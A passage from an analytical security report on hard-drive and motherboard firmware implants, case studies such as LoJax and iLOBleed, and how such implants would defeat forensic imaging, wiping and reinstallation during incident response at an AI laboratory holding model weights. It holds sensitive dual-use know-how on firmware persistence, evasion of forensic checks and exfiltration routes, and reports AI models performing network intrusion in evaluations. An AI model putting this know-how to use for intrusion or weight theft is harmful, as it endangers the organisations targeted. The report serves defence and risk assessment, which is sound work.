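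The change also existed only in the drive's working memory, so it would have disappeared when the power went off. Miceli had put off writing it permanently because a mistake would be harder to undo. The console attack then started working with an unmodified drive, and the project stopped. A disk implant has to survive a restart, so this was well short of one. Still, Miceli, who finished by writing, "I still have no idea how a hard drive works," had changed how a drive behaved in about a week.

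A published demonstration saves later researchers less work than one might expect. Miceli found copies of some drives' firmware online and already knew that Western Digital's private commands gave deeper access to its drives. But most of the useful-looking posts were more than 15 years old, and were either wrong or about other models. MalwareTech had made the same complaint in 2015.

AI could help with this sort of work, because it involves reading large amounts of unexplained code. Miceli did the first part of the project without AI, then announced a second part about using it on the other drives. The second part was to include identifying the unknown processor and giving Claude, Anthropic's AI model, access to a drive for debugging. Miceli thinks AI has largely removed the old reason for not publishing research on drive firmware, which was that it would help people write malware. The first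 part contains no results from the AI work, so it is unclear how many hours AI saved.

Tests on other devices provide firmer evidence. The security company Bishop Fox gave Claude an encrypted firmware file from a SonicWall network appliance and a one-line instruction to decrypt it. The model worked out the encryption, found the key and decrypted the file with only occasional human input. A senior researcher at the company had previously done the same work by hand.

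The appliance had to contain this key to read its own firmware. A drive that accepts only signed firmware does not contain the manufacturer's secret signing key, so the same approach would let an attacker read the code but not install a changed version.

PentesterLab (2026) describes how the security researcher Quentin Kaiser set an AI agent to study a Netgear cable modem, find flaws and write working exploits. The agent did much of the analysis, but Kaiser had first gained access to the hardware, set up the debugging tools and written guidance about the device. PentesterLab considers this preparation specialised and still difficult to automate. Miceli's drive needed similar preparation, and sometimes had to be switched off and on again before it would respond.

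To alter a drive remotely, an attacker must also break into the computer and gain administrator rights. AI models have become very good at breaking into networks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's design had gone through a security review, and the institute had not planted a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs.

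The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A real intrusion would probably be harder, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, a $50 attempt is cheap enough to repeat many times, and the test suggests that the break-in may now be a small part of the cost of infecting a drive.

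A second evaluation comes closer to firmware research because it uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares how well that model and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol find and exploit unknown flaws. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". These figures cover many kinds of system, so they are not a success rate for hard drives, but they show how quickly the relevant skills are improving.

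AI is likely to save less time and money on testing than on analysis. An implant meant for victims' computers needs long trials on every drive model it targets, and Zaddach and colleagues stopped before that stage. Some of the testing can run unattended, since they built equipment that restarted their drive automatically. But AI cannot make the platters spin faster, and someone still has to buy the drives, connect them and replace the ones that break.

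## Firmware implants found in real use since 2015

Nobody appears to have published a case of a disk implant in real use other than the Equation Group's. trulycrisp lists three kinds of component in which researchers have caught attackers using altered firmware: storage drives, motherboards, and the controllers that let administrators manage servers remotely. The only example for drives is the Equation Group's implant, and researchers have its installer but not the implant itself.

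Firmware implants in motherboards and management controllers are better documented than those in hard drives. Researchers recovered the actual implants and often explained how they had noticed them, which helps in judging why so little has been discovered about drive implants.

### Motherboard start-up firmware

A motherboard keeps its UEFI firmware in its own flash chip, so an implant there survives the installation of a new operating system. It would also survive replacing the drive, which Kaspersky recommended in 2015 for a suspected disk implant.

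ESET's *LoJax* (2018) describes the first such implant the company knew had reached a victim. The attackers modelled it on LoJack, a commercial program for tracing stolen laptops. LoJack has a module in the motherboard firmware that reinstalls the program if a thief wipes the disk. In May 2018 the security company Arbor Networks reported altered copies of LoJack's Windows program that contacted the attackers' servers. The copies differed from the original by a few tens of bytes, and many antivirus products let them run because LoJack was classed as legitimate software.

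ESET suspected that the attackers had also imitated LoJack's firmware module. Alongside the altered program, it found one tool that collected low-level settings, another that copied the motherboard's firmware, and a third that added a malicious module to the copy and wrote it back. ESET then searched data from its new firmware scanner and found the malicious module on at least one computer.

The LoJax tools for copying and writing firmware were on the same computer but dated from different times. ESET thinks the operators copied the firmware, checked that their changes would work, and returned later to install them. The Equation Group's operators may have worked the same way. The LoJax writing tool was made for one firmware image and worked only on old or badly configured motherboards.

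Kaspersky's *MosaicRegressor* describes an implant found by the motherboard firmware scanner that the company added to its products in early 2019. The attackers had built the implant from code that leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, a company that sold spyware. Each time the computer started, the implant could put a malicious program back into the folder from which Windows launches programs automatically. Kaspersky had no record of suspicious activity before the scanner's alarm, so the researchers could only guess how the attackers had altered the firmware. A leaked Hacking Team manual describes doing it with a USB stick, which would require physical access to the machine.

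LoJax also contained some of Hacking Team's code, so the leak saved both groups some work. Nobody has reported a comparable leak of drive firmware, so a group that wanted a disk implant would probably have much less existing code to build on.

Kaspersky's *More elusive and more persistent* (2022) describes MoonBounce, a stealthier motherboard implant. The earlier two added new modules to the firmware, but MoonBounce changed an existing one, so a check for unfamiliar modules would have missed it. It ran entirely in memory and left no trace on the hard drive. According to Kaspersky, the scanner detected MoonBounce in the spring of 2021, and the researchers learned of it from the scanner's logs at the end of that year, roughly half a year later if both dates are right.

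CosmicStrand is the oldest of the four motherboard implants, though Kaspersky described it last. Kaspersky's *CosmicStrand* estimates that attackers were using an early version by the end of 2016, nearly two years before ESET's report on LoJax. The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 wrote about that version in 2017. Kaspersky still counted LoJax as the first known case, MosaicRegressor as the second and MoonBounce as the third, so the count of published cases was wrong for several years. Dark Reading's *Rare 'CosmicStrand' UEFI Rootkit Swings into Cybercrime Orbit* lists Qihoo's discovery as the first.

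CosmicStrand infected Gigabyte and ASUS motherboards with the same chipset. Qihoo suggested that one owner might have bought an altered board second-hand, but Kaspersky could not confirm this. The implant could have lasted as long as the computer, but its two known command servers were reachable only for limited periods, separated by almost three years. The attackers may have made little use of the implant, or had other servers that nobody has found.

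### Server management controllers

Many servers contain a second, smaller computer for remote administration. It has its own processor, memory, storage and network connection, and it works even when the server is switched off. Hewlett Packard Enterprise calls its version iLO. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021) reports that the Iranian security company Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which attackers hid malware in iLO's firmware. Amnpardaz called the malware iLOBleed.

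When an administrator tried to update the firmware, iLOBleed blocked the update, imitated its progress on the screen and then displayed the new version number. The imitation was imperfect because the attackers had used an outdated image of iLO's interface, as Hulshof points out in *DIVD-2021-00039*, a notice from a Dutch group that warns owners of vulnerable systems.

Raiu had warned that an update might miss parts of a drive's firmware. A disk implant could in principle do worse by preventing the update and reporting success, as iLOBleed did. A drive's existing firmware normally receives the new version and reports the result, so a success message from a suspect drive is weak evidence that it is clean.

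The attackers also set iLOBleed to erase the server's disks repeatedly, so that a rebuilt server would lose its data again. Amnpardaz considered this a blatant mistake, because destroying data made very expensive malware more likely to be discovered. HPE (2022) said that the vulnerability affected only the fourth generation of iLO and that the company had issued a fix in 2017, about three years before the first known incidents.

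### Start-up programs on the disk

Most bootkits that researchers have found since 2015 alter the programs that load the operating system rather than the firmware. These programs are stored on a small disk partition, and Secure Boot's signature checks are supposed to stop altered versions from running.

ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023) describes the first publicly known bootkit to get past Secure Boot. Someone had been selling it on hacking forums for $5,000 since at least October 2022. BlackLotus included copies of genuine Microsoft start-up programs that contained a known flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022, but Secure Boot still accepted the old programs because they weren't on its revocation list. This left even fully updated Windows 11 computers vulnerable. BlackLotus could also turn off BitLocker, Windows' built-in disk encryption.

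Attackers have continued to target code that runs below the operating system. In 2025 intruders altered the start-up code of some Cisco firewalls. Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) describes a bootkit that resembles BlackLotus and exploits the same flaw, which Microsoft had fixed more than four years earlier. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) reports that the attackers used BlackX after gaining administrator access to diplomatic networks in Central Asia.

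The six cases published before BlackX compare as follows:

| Malware | Location | Published | Discoverer | How it came to light | Known victims | Suspected operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmicStrand | Motherboard firmware | 2017 (early version), July 2022 | Qihoo 360, then Kaspersky | Kaspersky found it on customers' computers | A few, in China, Vietnam, Iran and Russia | Chinese-speaking group |
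| LoJax | Motherboard firmware | September 2018 | ESET | Related Windows malware, then a firmware scan | At least one | Sednit, also called Fancy Bear |
| MosaicRegressor | Motherboard firmware | October 2020 | Kaspersky | Firmware scan | Two | Chinese-speaking group |
| iLOBleed | Management controller | December 2021 | Amnpardaz | Investigation of attacks that wiped servers | Several incidents in Iran | Unknown |
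| MoonBounce | Motherboard firmware | January 2022 | Kaspersky | Firmware scan | One | APT41, a Chinese-speaking group |
| BlackLotus | Start-up programs on the disk | March 2023 | ESET | Related Windows malware | Unknown, but ESET found few samples | Unknown buyers |

The victim counts for LoJax, MosaicRegressor and MoonBounce include only computers with the firmware implant. The group behind each implant had infected more machines with ordinary malware. SecurityWeek noted that Amnpardaz had said only that iLOBleed's victims were organisations in Iran.

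### How the implants came to light

Most of what is known about motherboard implants comes from ESET's and Kaspersky's scanners. ESET could not confirm that LoJax's firmware module had reached a victim until it had a scanner, and Kaspersky's scanner found MosaicRegressor and MoonBounce. Discovery dates are therefore poor evidence of when attackers began using these implants. CosmicStrand was already in use in 2016, and Kaspersky ended its report on it by asking what the same attackers might be using now.

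Researchers found LoJax and BlackLotus through ordinary Windows malware. ESET first noticed BlackLotus in late 2022, when its products detected a small malware downloader on a few computers. Similarities in the code led its researchers to six installers, and then to the bootkit. Kaspersky also found the disk module through ordinary malware, which it had come across by chance.

This way of finding implants depends on attackers leaving traces in the operating system, and those traces are often too few to reconstruct the attack. Kaspersky could not establish how any of the three motherboard implants it reported had got into the firmware. ESET had the LoJax installation tools but was not certain how they had reached the computer.

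The attackers who used iLOBleed drew attention to themselves by destroying data. A spy who only read a server's files would have given the owner much less reason to investigate.

Kaspersky and ESET both describe their scanners as examining the motherboard's firmware. Neither company reports using its scanner on the firmware inside a drive. A drive implant is more likely to be discovered through its installer or the spyware it reinstalls on the computer. The operators might also reveal it by mistake, such as by breaking the drive.

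### Why there are so few known cases

In its report on MosaicRegressor, Kaspersky gave three reasons why altered motherboard firmware is rarely seen: few people can inspect firmware, implants are difficult to install, and an attacker who uses one risks exposing a valuable tool. All three reasons also apply to drives, but the evidence for each differs.

There is good evidence that attackers have easier options than firmware implants. According to ESET, a bootkit on the disk can do almost everything a firmware implant can, without defeating the protections on the motherboard's flash chip. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) also identifies 11 Microsoft-signed start-up programs that let attackers bypass Secure Boot through flaws about ten years old.

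The motherboard is also often a better target than the drive. An implant there survives a change of drive, and nearly every manufacturer builds on the same code, EDK II, whereas a drive attacker has to adapt an implant to each family of drives. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, describes a flaw in EDK II's network start-up feature that had gone unnoticed for 16 years, even though researchers had searched for similar bugs after finding some in 2024.

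Kaspersky notes that formatting the disk and reinstalling the operating system typically removes a bootkit, and at least two companies' scanners now check for motherboard implants. An attacker who expected a careful clean-up could still have a reason to target the hard drive's firmware instead.

Attackers also seem to reserve firmware implants for a small share of their targets. MosaicRegressor's ordinary malware reached several dozen victims, but Kaspersky found the firmware implant on only two of their computers. ESET thinks most computers with the altered LoJack program never had the firmware module, which the attackers probably installed only in important organisations and where the hardware allowed it. MoonBounce was on one machine in a network where several others had ordinary malware. The Equation Group's disk module fits the same pattern, with only a few known victims among the group's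 more than 500.

These comparisons are more informative than the number of implants alone, because in each case one company looked for both kinds of malware among the same group's victims. They are still imperfect, because some of MosaicRegressor's victims date from 2017, two years before Kaspersky had a firmware scanner, so the company may never have checked their firmware. CosmicStrand does not fit the pattern well, because all its known victims used Kaspersky's free antivirus and the company could not connect them to any organisation or industry.

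The third reason, that few defenders can look for firmware implants, is hard to measure but clearly matters. Kaspersky said in 2022 that most security products could not detect malware in motherboard firmware without a feature for scanning that firmware. Cochavi Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Peacock*, a proposal for a new monitoring tool, that defenders still lacked practical ways to watch what happens before the operating system starts.

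Leaked documents provide more direct evidence of missed implants. The NSA had deployed IRATEMONK by 2008, so attackers were apparently using altered drives for about seven years before any security company reported it. ESET noted in 2018 that leaks had also revealed motherboard implants made by Hacking Team and the CIA, although nobody had publicly reported a victim infected with either.

Scanners have run on many customers' computers for years and found very few motherboard implants, so much of the scarcity is probably due to attackers having easier options and showing restraint. It is too early to conclude the same about drives, because nobody has published a comparable search.

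### What one known case can show

A simple calculation shows how little a low count reveals when detection is poor. Suppose that each disk implant has a 1 in 100 chance of ever becoming publicly known. This figure is an assumption chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. On average:

known cases = actual cases × chance of detection

One known case then suggests about 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 actual cases. But chance has a large effect when the numbers are this small:

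| Actual implants | Chance that none becomes known | Chance that exactly one does | Chance that two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9% | Under 1% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 300 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| 500 | Under 1% | 3% | 96% |

If there were 100 implants, finding none would be as likely as finding exactly one. Finding exactly one would also be about equally likely whether there were 10 implants or 370. The number of known cases therefore gives only a very rough idea of the total, even to someone who knows the chance of detection.

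The assumed chance that an implant becomes known matters even more. If it were 1 in 10, one known case would suggest about ten implants, and if it were 1 in 1,000, about a thousand. The calculation is not evidence that a hundred altered drives exist. The effort of adapting an implant to each drive family and attackers' sparing use of motherboard implants both suggest a small number.

The table is also based on the unrealistic assumption that discoveries are independent. Once researchers have one sample, they can search for related ones, as Kaspersky did when it used a single module to find hundreds of Equation Group victims. Discoveries therefore tend to come in clusters after a long period with none. Researchers can't yet begin such a search for the disk implant because nobody has a sample of it.

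Network cards and graphics cards also run firmware, but trulycrisp names neither. If nobody scans a component and the attackers leave no trace elsewhere, the chance of detection is close to zero. The public record would then probably show no cases even if attackers had altered ten thousand such devices.

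## How incident response would fare at an AI laboratory

Nobody has published a case of a disk implant at an AI laboratory, but enough is known about such implants to work through a hypothetical one. An engineer's workstation can access the laboratory's network storage, where the engineer's account can read model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Intruders infect the workstation with spyware, gain administrator rights and install a disk implant in its only drive. The implant works as the NSA's catalogue describes IRATEMONK, substituting the boot record at some startups to reinstall the spyware. The intruders then delete their installer.

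The laboratory's response team follows current guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) divide the work into detecting, responding to and recovering from incidents. They leave out detailed procedures, which they say change too often for a fixed document. The team therefore has to choose its own tools, most of which usually rely on the drive's firmware.

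### Detection by software on the workstation

Monitoring software reports that an unfamiliar program on the workstation has contacted an unknown server. The team finds the spyware, scans the rest of the disk and gets no further alarms. It concludes that it has found all the malicious code on the machine.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that software running on a computer can inspect every place where code might be hidden. A scanner requests numbered blocks from the drive, and the altered firmware is not in any of them. The team is also unlikely to notice a slowdown, which was under 1% in the laboratory test.

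The team was lucky to get an alarm. If the spyware had deleted itself after altering the drive, as in the attack Zaddach and colleagues imagined, a scanner would have found nothing.

Nelson and colleagues recommend monitoring hardware as well as software for signs of tampering. They also advise looking for signs of persistence beyond the machines known to be affected, and warn that a superficial search may let an incident continue indefinitely. This is good advice, but a team can follow it only with a tool that can inspect the relevant component. Motherboard scanners exist, but no comparable product for drives is known.

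The next step, containment, works much better. Disconnecting the workstation and suspending the engineer's account stops the spyware from reaching the weights or its command server, whatever firmware the drive is running.

### Copying the drive as evidence

An investigator removes the drive and connects it to a laboratory computer through a write blocker, a device that prevents the computer from changing the drive's contents. The copying software requests every numbered block, then calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of both the data it received and the finished copy. The two hashes match, so the investigator concludes that the copy is a true record of the disk.

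A matching hash shows only that the copy is the same as what the drive returned. If the firmware supplied the genuine boot record during copying, the copy contains that record and the hash still matches. The copy is still useful, because an implant that substitutes only the boot record leaves the spyware's files and the system's logs unchanged. The investigator can reconstruct much of the intrusion from these but will find no sign of the implant.

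Underhill, Oyinloye and colleagues, in *Forensic Trails Obfuscation and Preservation via Hard Drive Firmware*, tested how well common tools cope with a drive that gives false information. They changed a 320-gigabyte drive so that it reported a capacity of 120 gigabytes, then tried to recover four files from it:

| Tool | Before Windows set up the disk | After Windows gave it a drive letter |
|---|---|---|
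| FTK Imager (forensic) | All four files | Traces only |
| FEX Imager (forensic) | All four files | Traces only |
| EaseUS (data recovery) | All four files | Three files |
| Recuva (data recovery) | None | Three files, one of them altered |

The forensic programs accepted the false capacity. One also displayed an all-zero serial number, which an alert analyst might have questioned. Underhill and colleagues concluded that most tools can reveal such changes if the analyst notices small inconsistencies and compares several programs.

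That conclusion probably does not extend to a disk implant. The test drive misreported its size, but nothing suggests it returned false contents for the blocks it did report. Because the tools could access only 120 gigabytes, the files they recovered were probably in that part of the disk. If a drive returned a false boot record, every program would receive the same false data, so comparing programs would not help.

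Solid-state drives add another difficulty. Coastal Carolina University's *SSD Forensics* explains that a solid-state drive may change its internal state whenever it has power, even behind a write blocker. Two copies of an untampered drive might therefore differ, so a difference is weak evidence of tampering. The university recommends advanced methods such as removing the memory chips and reading them directly. This bypasses the drive's firmware, but few response teams would do it for a single workstation.

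A specialist who read the system area of a hard drive might still find the hidden storage empty because, according to trulycrisp, the Equation Group's disk module could overwrite the stored data with zeros. The altered firmware would still be there, provided the team had kept the drive. Nelson and colleagues recommend preserving evidence under the organisation's own rules, but many teams would keep a copy of the disk's contents and reuse the drive. The copy would not include the altered firmware, and the drive could be the first publicly documented sample of a disk implant.

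### Wiping

For wiping, the team turns to a separate NIST guide, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which describes three methods. "Clear" overwrites all the storage a user can address. "Purge" makes the old data unrecoverable even in an advanced laboratory, usually through special commands built into the drive, but may leave the drive usable. "Destroy" makes the data and the drive unusable.

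The team chooses purge, the drive reports success, and the team concludes that nothing the intruders left remains on it. This wrongly assumes that a method for removing data also restores the device. The guide is meant to prevent the next person who handles a drive from reading what the last owner stored, and a purge can do that perfectly without replacing the drive's firmware.

Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote in a July 2025 draft that it is a common misconception that a wiped drive will be like one fresh from the factory. NIST replaced the draft with a final edition that September. They were writing about settings, but the warning applies even more strongly to firmware.

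The drive's firmware also carries out the special commands and reports the result. The draft says that using them requires trust in the manufacturer. To verify a wipe, it recommends checking the reported status, any errors and the drive's health, and says that sampling the contents is normally unnecessary. NIST's notice about the final edition, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, says that edition also covers how to establish trust in the manufacturer's implementation. But trust in the manufacturer is little help once an intruder has changed the firmware.

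SNIA's *Storage Sanitization*, a talk from a storage industry association, lists compromised firmware among customers' worries about wiping. The implant in this case does not need to fake a wipe, because it survives a real one.

### Reinstallation

The team installs a new operating system from a trusted USB stick and compares the installed files with the publisher's hashes. Every file matches. The team concludes that the workstation will now run only the software it has just installed.

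Comparing files read back from a drive with what the computer wrote is a weak test of whether the drive always returns the data it was given, partly because the computer may read recently written files from its own memory instead of the drive. Restarting the computer and comparing the files again removes this problem, but the implant can still return genuine data during the check and a false boot record at a later start.

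Replacing the drive before reinstalling would remove this implant, but *UEFI bootkits* (2026) points out that it would not remove malware in the motherboard's flash chip.

### Return to service

Nelson and colleagues recommend checking restored systems for signs of compromise before anyone uses them, and monitoring them afterwards. The team scans the workstation, watches it for a day and sees nothing unusual. It then closes the incident, gives the engineer a new password and restores their access to the weights.

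Several restarts later, the drive supplies the attacker's boot record and the spyware returns. When another alarm sounds, the team sees a familiar infection on a machine it thought was clean. It assumes that a second infection requires a second break-in, so it concludes that someone has again tricked the engineer into opening a malicious file. If the team repeats the same clean-up, the spyware will return.

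The new password makes matters worse, because the engineer types it into a computer that the intruders can control again. Nelson and colleagues list changing passwords as a recovery step, but the engineer should start using new passwords only after moving to hardware that the team has reason to trust.

The guidance allows for a case like this. In a note on recovery, Nelson and colleagues write that after an intrusion by a highly sophisticated attacker whose full methods remain unknown, "it may be necessary to go as far as replacing the hardware" of all the compromised systems. A team that followed the note would remove the implant by replacing the workstation.

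It is hard to know when the note applies. The team saw ordinary-looking spyware, with no sign that the attacker could rewrite a drive. The Fanny worm looked like common criminal malware and went unrecognised for about six years. If a machine has access to model weights, the value of the target may be a better reason to replace the hardware than how sophisticated the malware looks.

### What limits the attacker

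The imaginary workstation starts from a traditional boot record, which helps the intruders. Newer computers generally load a start-up program from a partition on the disk instead. To work on these machines, the implant would have to alter that program as the computer read it and get past Secure Boot.

Storage systems are another obstacle. IRATEMONK did not support RAID, which many servers use. Large collections of weights are also likely to be on network storage. The drive in the engineer's workstation would hold only what the engineer copied to it, and an implant there could not by itself read another machine's disks.

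The implant has to act through the computer or the network to steal anything more. The spyware it installs runs in the computer's memory, opens files through the operating system and sends data over a network connection. The laboratory has a chance to detect or block the spyware at each step.

The amount of data matters as well. Take a model with 500 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, which comes to one terabyte. An attacker might try to get it out in one of three ways:

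| Route | Capacity | Moving 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden messages through a web forum | 74 kilobytes a second | About 156 days |
| Hidden storage in the system area | 33.5 megabytes at a time | Nearly 30,000 loads |
| Spyware using an ordinary network connection | 1 gigabit a second | About 2 hours 13 minutes |

The first rate comes from Zaddach and colleagues' test on an emulated drive. The time is simply the size divided by the speed:

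1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 74,000 bytes per second ≈ 13.5 million seconds ≈ 156 days

The traffic would be hard to hide, even if a patient spy were willing to wait five months. Each comment in the test returned about three kilobytes of stolen data, so stealing a terabyte would take about 325 million comments, or roughly 24 every second for five months. At eight kilobytes each, the comments would total about 2.7 terabytes, far more than the weights. An engineer's workstation would also be unlikely to host a public forum.

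The Equation Group's disk module allowed 33.5 megabytes for its probable covert store, which could hold about 0.003% of the model. But a common size for an encryption key is only 32 bytes, so the same space could hold more than a million keys. A single password that opens the weight storage would be much more useful to an intruder than that fragment of the weights.

The store also survives wiping, which creates a risk when a drive leaves the building. Chandramouli and Hibbard treat a drive exchanged under warranty as outside the organisation's control. A laboratory might wipe such a drive correctly and still send away passwords that the implant had saved. The attacker would then have to obtain that particular drive, which is less practical than stealing the passwords over the network.

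The third route is by far the fastest, and it does not depend on the drive's firmware. The time assumes that nothing else is using the connection and nobody stops the transfer. An intruder with working spyware and a valid account would use this route, and the laboratory's limits on outgoing data would matter more than the drive's capabilities.

A disk implant is useful mainly for regaining access. After an incident, the laboratory closes the original way in, changes passwords and deletes the spyware. An ordinary intruder would then have to break in again, but one with a disk implant only has to wait for a restart. The implant saves more effort the harder it would be to break in again. It saves little against a laboratory where staff regularly open malicious attachments, and the most against a careful organisation that has just improved its defences.

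### Rented servers

AI developers also rent computers from other companies. A customer who rents a virtual machine normally has no direct access to the physical drive, but one who rents a whole server often does and, as Zaddach and colleagues pointed out, could leave altered firmware for the next customer.

The security company Eclypsium tested a very similar idea in 2019, in research it called Cloudborne. Its researchers rented a physical server from IBM's cloud service, harmlessly changed a single bit in the firmware of the server's management controller, and created an extra user account on the controller. They then returned the server and rented the same one again. IBM's clean-up had removed the account but left the altered firmware in place.

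IBM responded by rewriting the controllers' firmware before giving servers to new customers. It rated the problem low severity, while Eclypsium rated it critical. The experiment showed that a real provider's clean-up could miss altered firmware, but it did not involve drives, and the researchers attacked no other customer. Rewriting a drive's firmware between customers would be less reassuring, because an ordinary update may replace only parts of it.

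A rented server is a more serious concern for an AI laboratory than for many other customers, because an implant left by a previous customer might have access to the laboratory's weights as soon as they are loaded. The NIST guide on wiping is mainly about protecting the customer who is leaving, so a laboratory that wants protection from earlier customers has to ask the provider which firmware it checks or replaces, and whether that includes the drives' firmware.

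### The Cisco firewall intrusions

The 2025 attacks on Cisco firewalls are a useful test of this reasoning because the intruders altered code that an ordinary upgrade did not replace. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), government agencies told Cisco about the attacks in May. The attackers broke in through previously unknown flaws and changed the read-only memory on some devices, which they could rewrite despite its name. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 25-03* (2025), a notice from the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, quotes an official warning that the change persisted "through reboot and system upgrade". Cisco believed the attackers had been capable of this since at least 2024.

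On 25 September 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued *ED 25-03*, which ordered federal agencies to account for every affected device, collect evidence and check for compromise. They then had to disconnect devices that Cisco no longer supported and upgrade those they were keeping. Agencies had until the end of the following day to send CISA copies of the firewalls' memory (CISA, 2025).

CISA's order called for copying a firewall's memory before upgrading it, because the restart can erase that memory and the best evidence of an intrusion with it. The hypothetical laboratory should likewise have preserved the evidence on its drive first. CISA also knew what to look for, and later offered a scanner that searches the memory copies for traces of a bootkit called RayInitiator. Defenders cannot build a similar scanner for the Equation Group's disk implant without a sample of it.

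Even with a detailed order, some organisations did too little. In a November 2025 update, CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* reported that several believed they had installed the necessary updates when they had not. The team at the imaginary laboratory at least avoided this mistake, which is more ordinary than a hidden implant and probably much more common.

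In 2026, CISA described another piece of malware on Cisco firewalls, FIRESTARTER, which could survive restarts and firmware patches. CISA warned that attackers could use it to return to a device without exploiting the original flaws again. An organisation could install the correct update and still have an intruder inside. According to HSToday's *CISA Warns of FIRESTARTER Malware Targeting Cisco ASA Firewall Products*, the agency added required actions to its order.

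FIRESTARTER gave its operators the same advantage that a disk implant would give an intruder at the laboratory. The case also shows that an update that closes a flaw removes the intruder only if it replaces everything the intruder changed.

### Barracuda's advice to replace devices

Barracuda Networks, which sells devices that filter email, faced a similar problem in 2023. Attackers had been exploiting a flaw in its Email Security Gateway since October 2022. Barracuda discovered the flaw in May and sent a fix to every device within days. In June it told affected customers to replace their devices immediately, whatever updates they had installed. The FBI repeated this advice in August, after finding the fixes ineffective.

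Barracuda had good reason to distrust its own fix, because Mandiant, the security company that investigated the attacks, found that the intruders had responded to the clean-up by installing new malware on selected victims' devices. Some of this malware could get into backups of a device's settings, so a customer who followed the advice and replaced the device could infect the new one by restoring the old settings.

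Mandiant described malware in the devices' software and published no evidence of a firmware implant like the Equation Group's. Replacement was still reasonable because the attackers were skilled and adapting quickly, and Barracuda could not be sure it knew everything they had changed. These are almost exactly the conditions in the NIST guidance. Barracuda also advised replacing only the compromised devices, which were a small share of the total.

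The most useful lesson for an AI laboratory comes from the infected backups. Replacing a machine may not remove the infection if the team then restores files from the old one. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before using them, which matters even more after a sophisticated intrusion because the attacker may expect the victim to replace the hardware.

### The agency that destroyed its keyboards

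The US Economic Development Administration (EDA), a small agency in the Department of Commerce, made the opposite mistake. In December 2011 the department warned it of a possible malware infection. The first message mistakenly listed 146 components, and the department corrected the number to two the next day. But it did not clearly say that the first list was wrong, and the agency went on believing that most of its systems were infected.

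The agency cut itself off from the department's network in January 2012 and hired a security contractor. The contractor first found signs of very persistent malware, but these turned out to be false alarms. It found common malware on only six components, which staff could have cleaned by ordinary means. But the agency wanted a guarantee that no infection could remain, and nobody could give one. Its chief information officer decided that the risk of persistent malware from a foreign state justified destroying all the agency's equipment.

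The department's inspector general reviewed the response in a 2013 report. The agency had destroyed desktop computers, printers, cameras, keyboards and mice worth $170,500. It stopped in August 2012 because it had run out of money, and had planned to destroy another $3 million worth of equipment. The whole response cost more than $2.7 million, over half of the agency's annual technology budget:

| Item | Cost |
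|---|---|
| Temporary computer systems | $1,061,000 |
| Investigation and recovery by the contractor | $823,000 |
| Help with long-term recovery | $688,000 |
| Value of the destroyed equipment | $170,500 |
| Destroying it | $4,300 |
| Total | $2,746,800 |

The destroyed equipment, including the keyboards that made the case famous, accounted for only about 6% of the cost. Most of the money went on investigating a very small infection and on working without normal systems. The agency's most expensive mistake was misjudging the scale of the incident, which it could have corrected by checking the list of affected components. Nelson and colleagues call estimating an incident's size one of the most challenging parts of incident response.

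The agency's fear was less absurd than its response, since malware that could survive a wipe did exist. IRATEMONK was already in use by 2008. But any computer could conceivably carry such malware, so the possibility alone cannot justify destroying a particular one. There has to be a reason to suspect that machine, such as a known intrusion or access to something a capable attacker would want.

### Too little or too much

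A rough calculation helps to separate the two mistakes. Replacing hardware is worthwhile if the chance that it will lead to a serious loss is greater than:

cost of replacement ÷ size of the loss

Suppose that the theft of a laboratory's weights would cost it $100 million, a new drive costs $300 and a new workstation costs $5,000. These figures are illustrative, and the theft could easily cost much more. Replacing the drive makes sense if keeping it has more than a 3 in a million chance of leading to the theft. For the whole workstation, the threshold is 1 in 20,000. Replacing 1,000 workstations would cost $5 million, which makes sense if keeping them has more than a 5% chance of leading to the theft.

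By these estimates, the laboratory should replace the infected workstation without waiting for proof of an implant. An intruder is known to have had administrator rights on a machine with access to the weights, so the chance of an implant is probably above the 1 in 20,000 needed to justify replacement. Replacing the whole computer also removes the motherboard, which the published cases suggest is at least as likely as the hard drive to contain an implant. Replacing the building's other computers would be justified only if the team found evidence that the intruders had reached them.

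The imaginary team identified the affected machine but did not clean it thoroughly enough, while the EDA was as thorough as possible with equipment that mostly had nothing wrong with it. These are different kinds of mistake, so a laboratory can be thorough with a few important machines without doing the same to all of them.

The team could also wipe the old workstation, reinstall the operating system, and restart it many times while disconnected from every network, watching for the spyware. If malware appeared, the hardware would be the most likely source, and moving the drive to another isolated machine would help show which part was responsible. Finding nothing would prove little, because the implant might stay inactive for longer than the test lasted. The engineer would be working on a new computer in the meantime, so the team would not need to rush.

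## Defences against a rewritten drive and how well they have been tested

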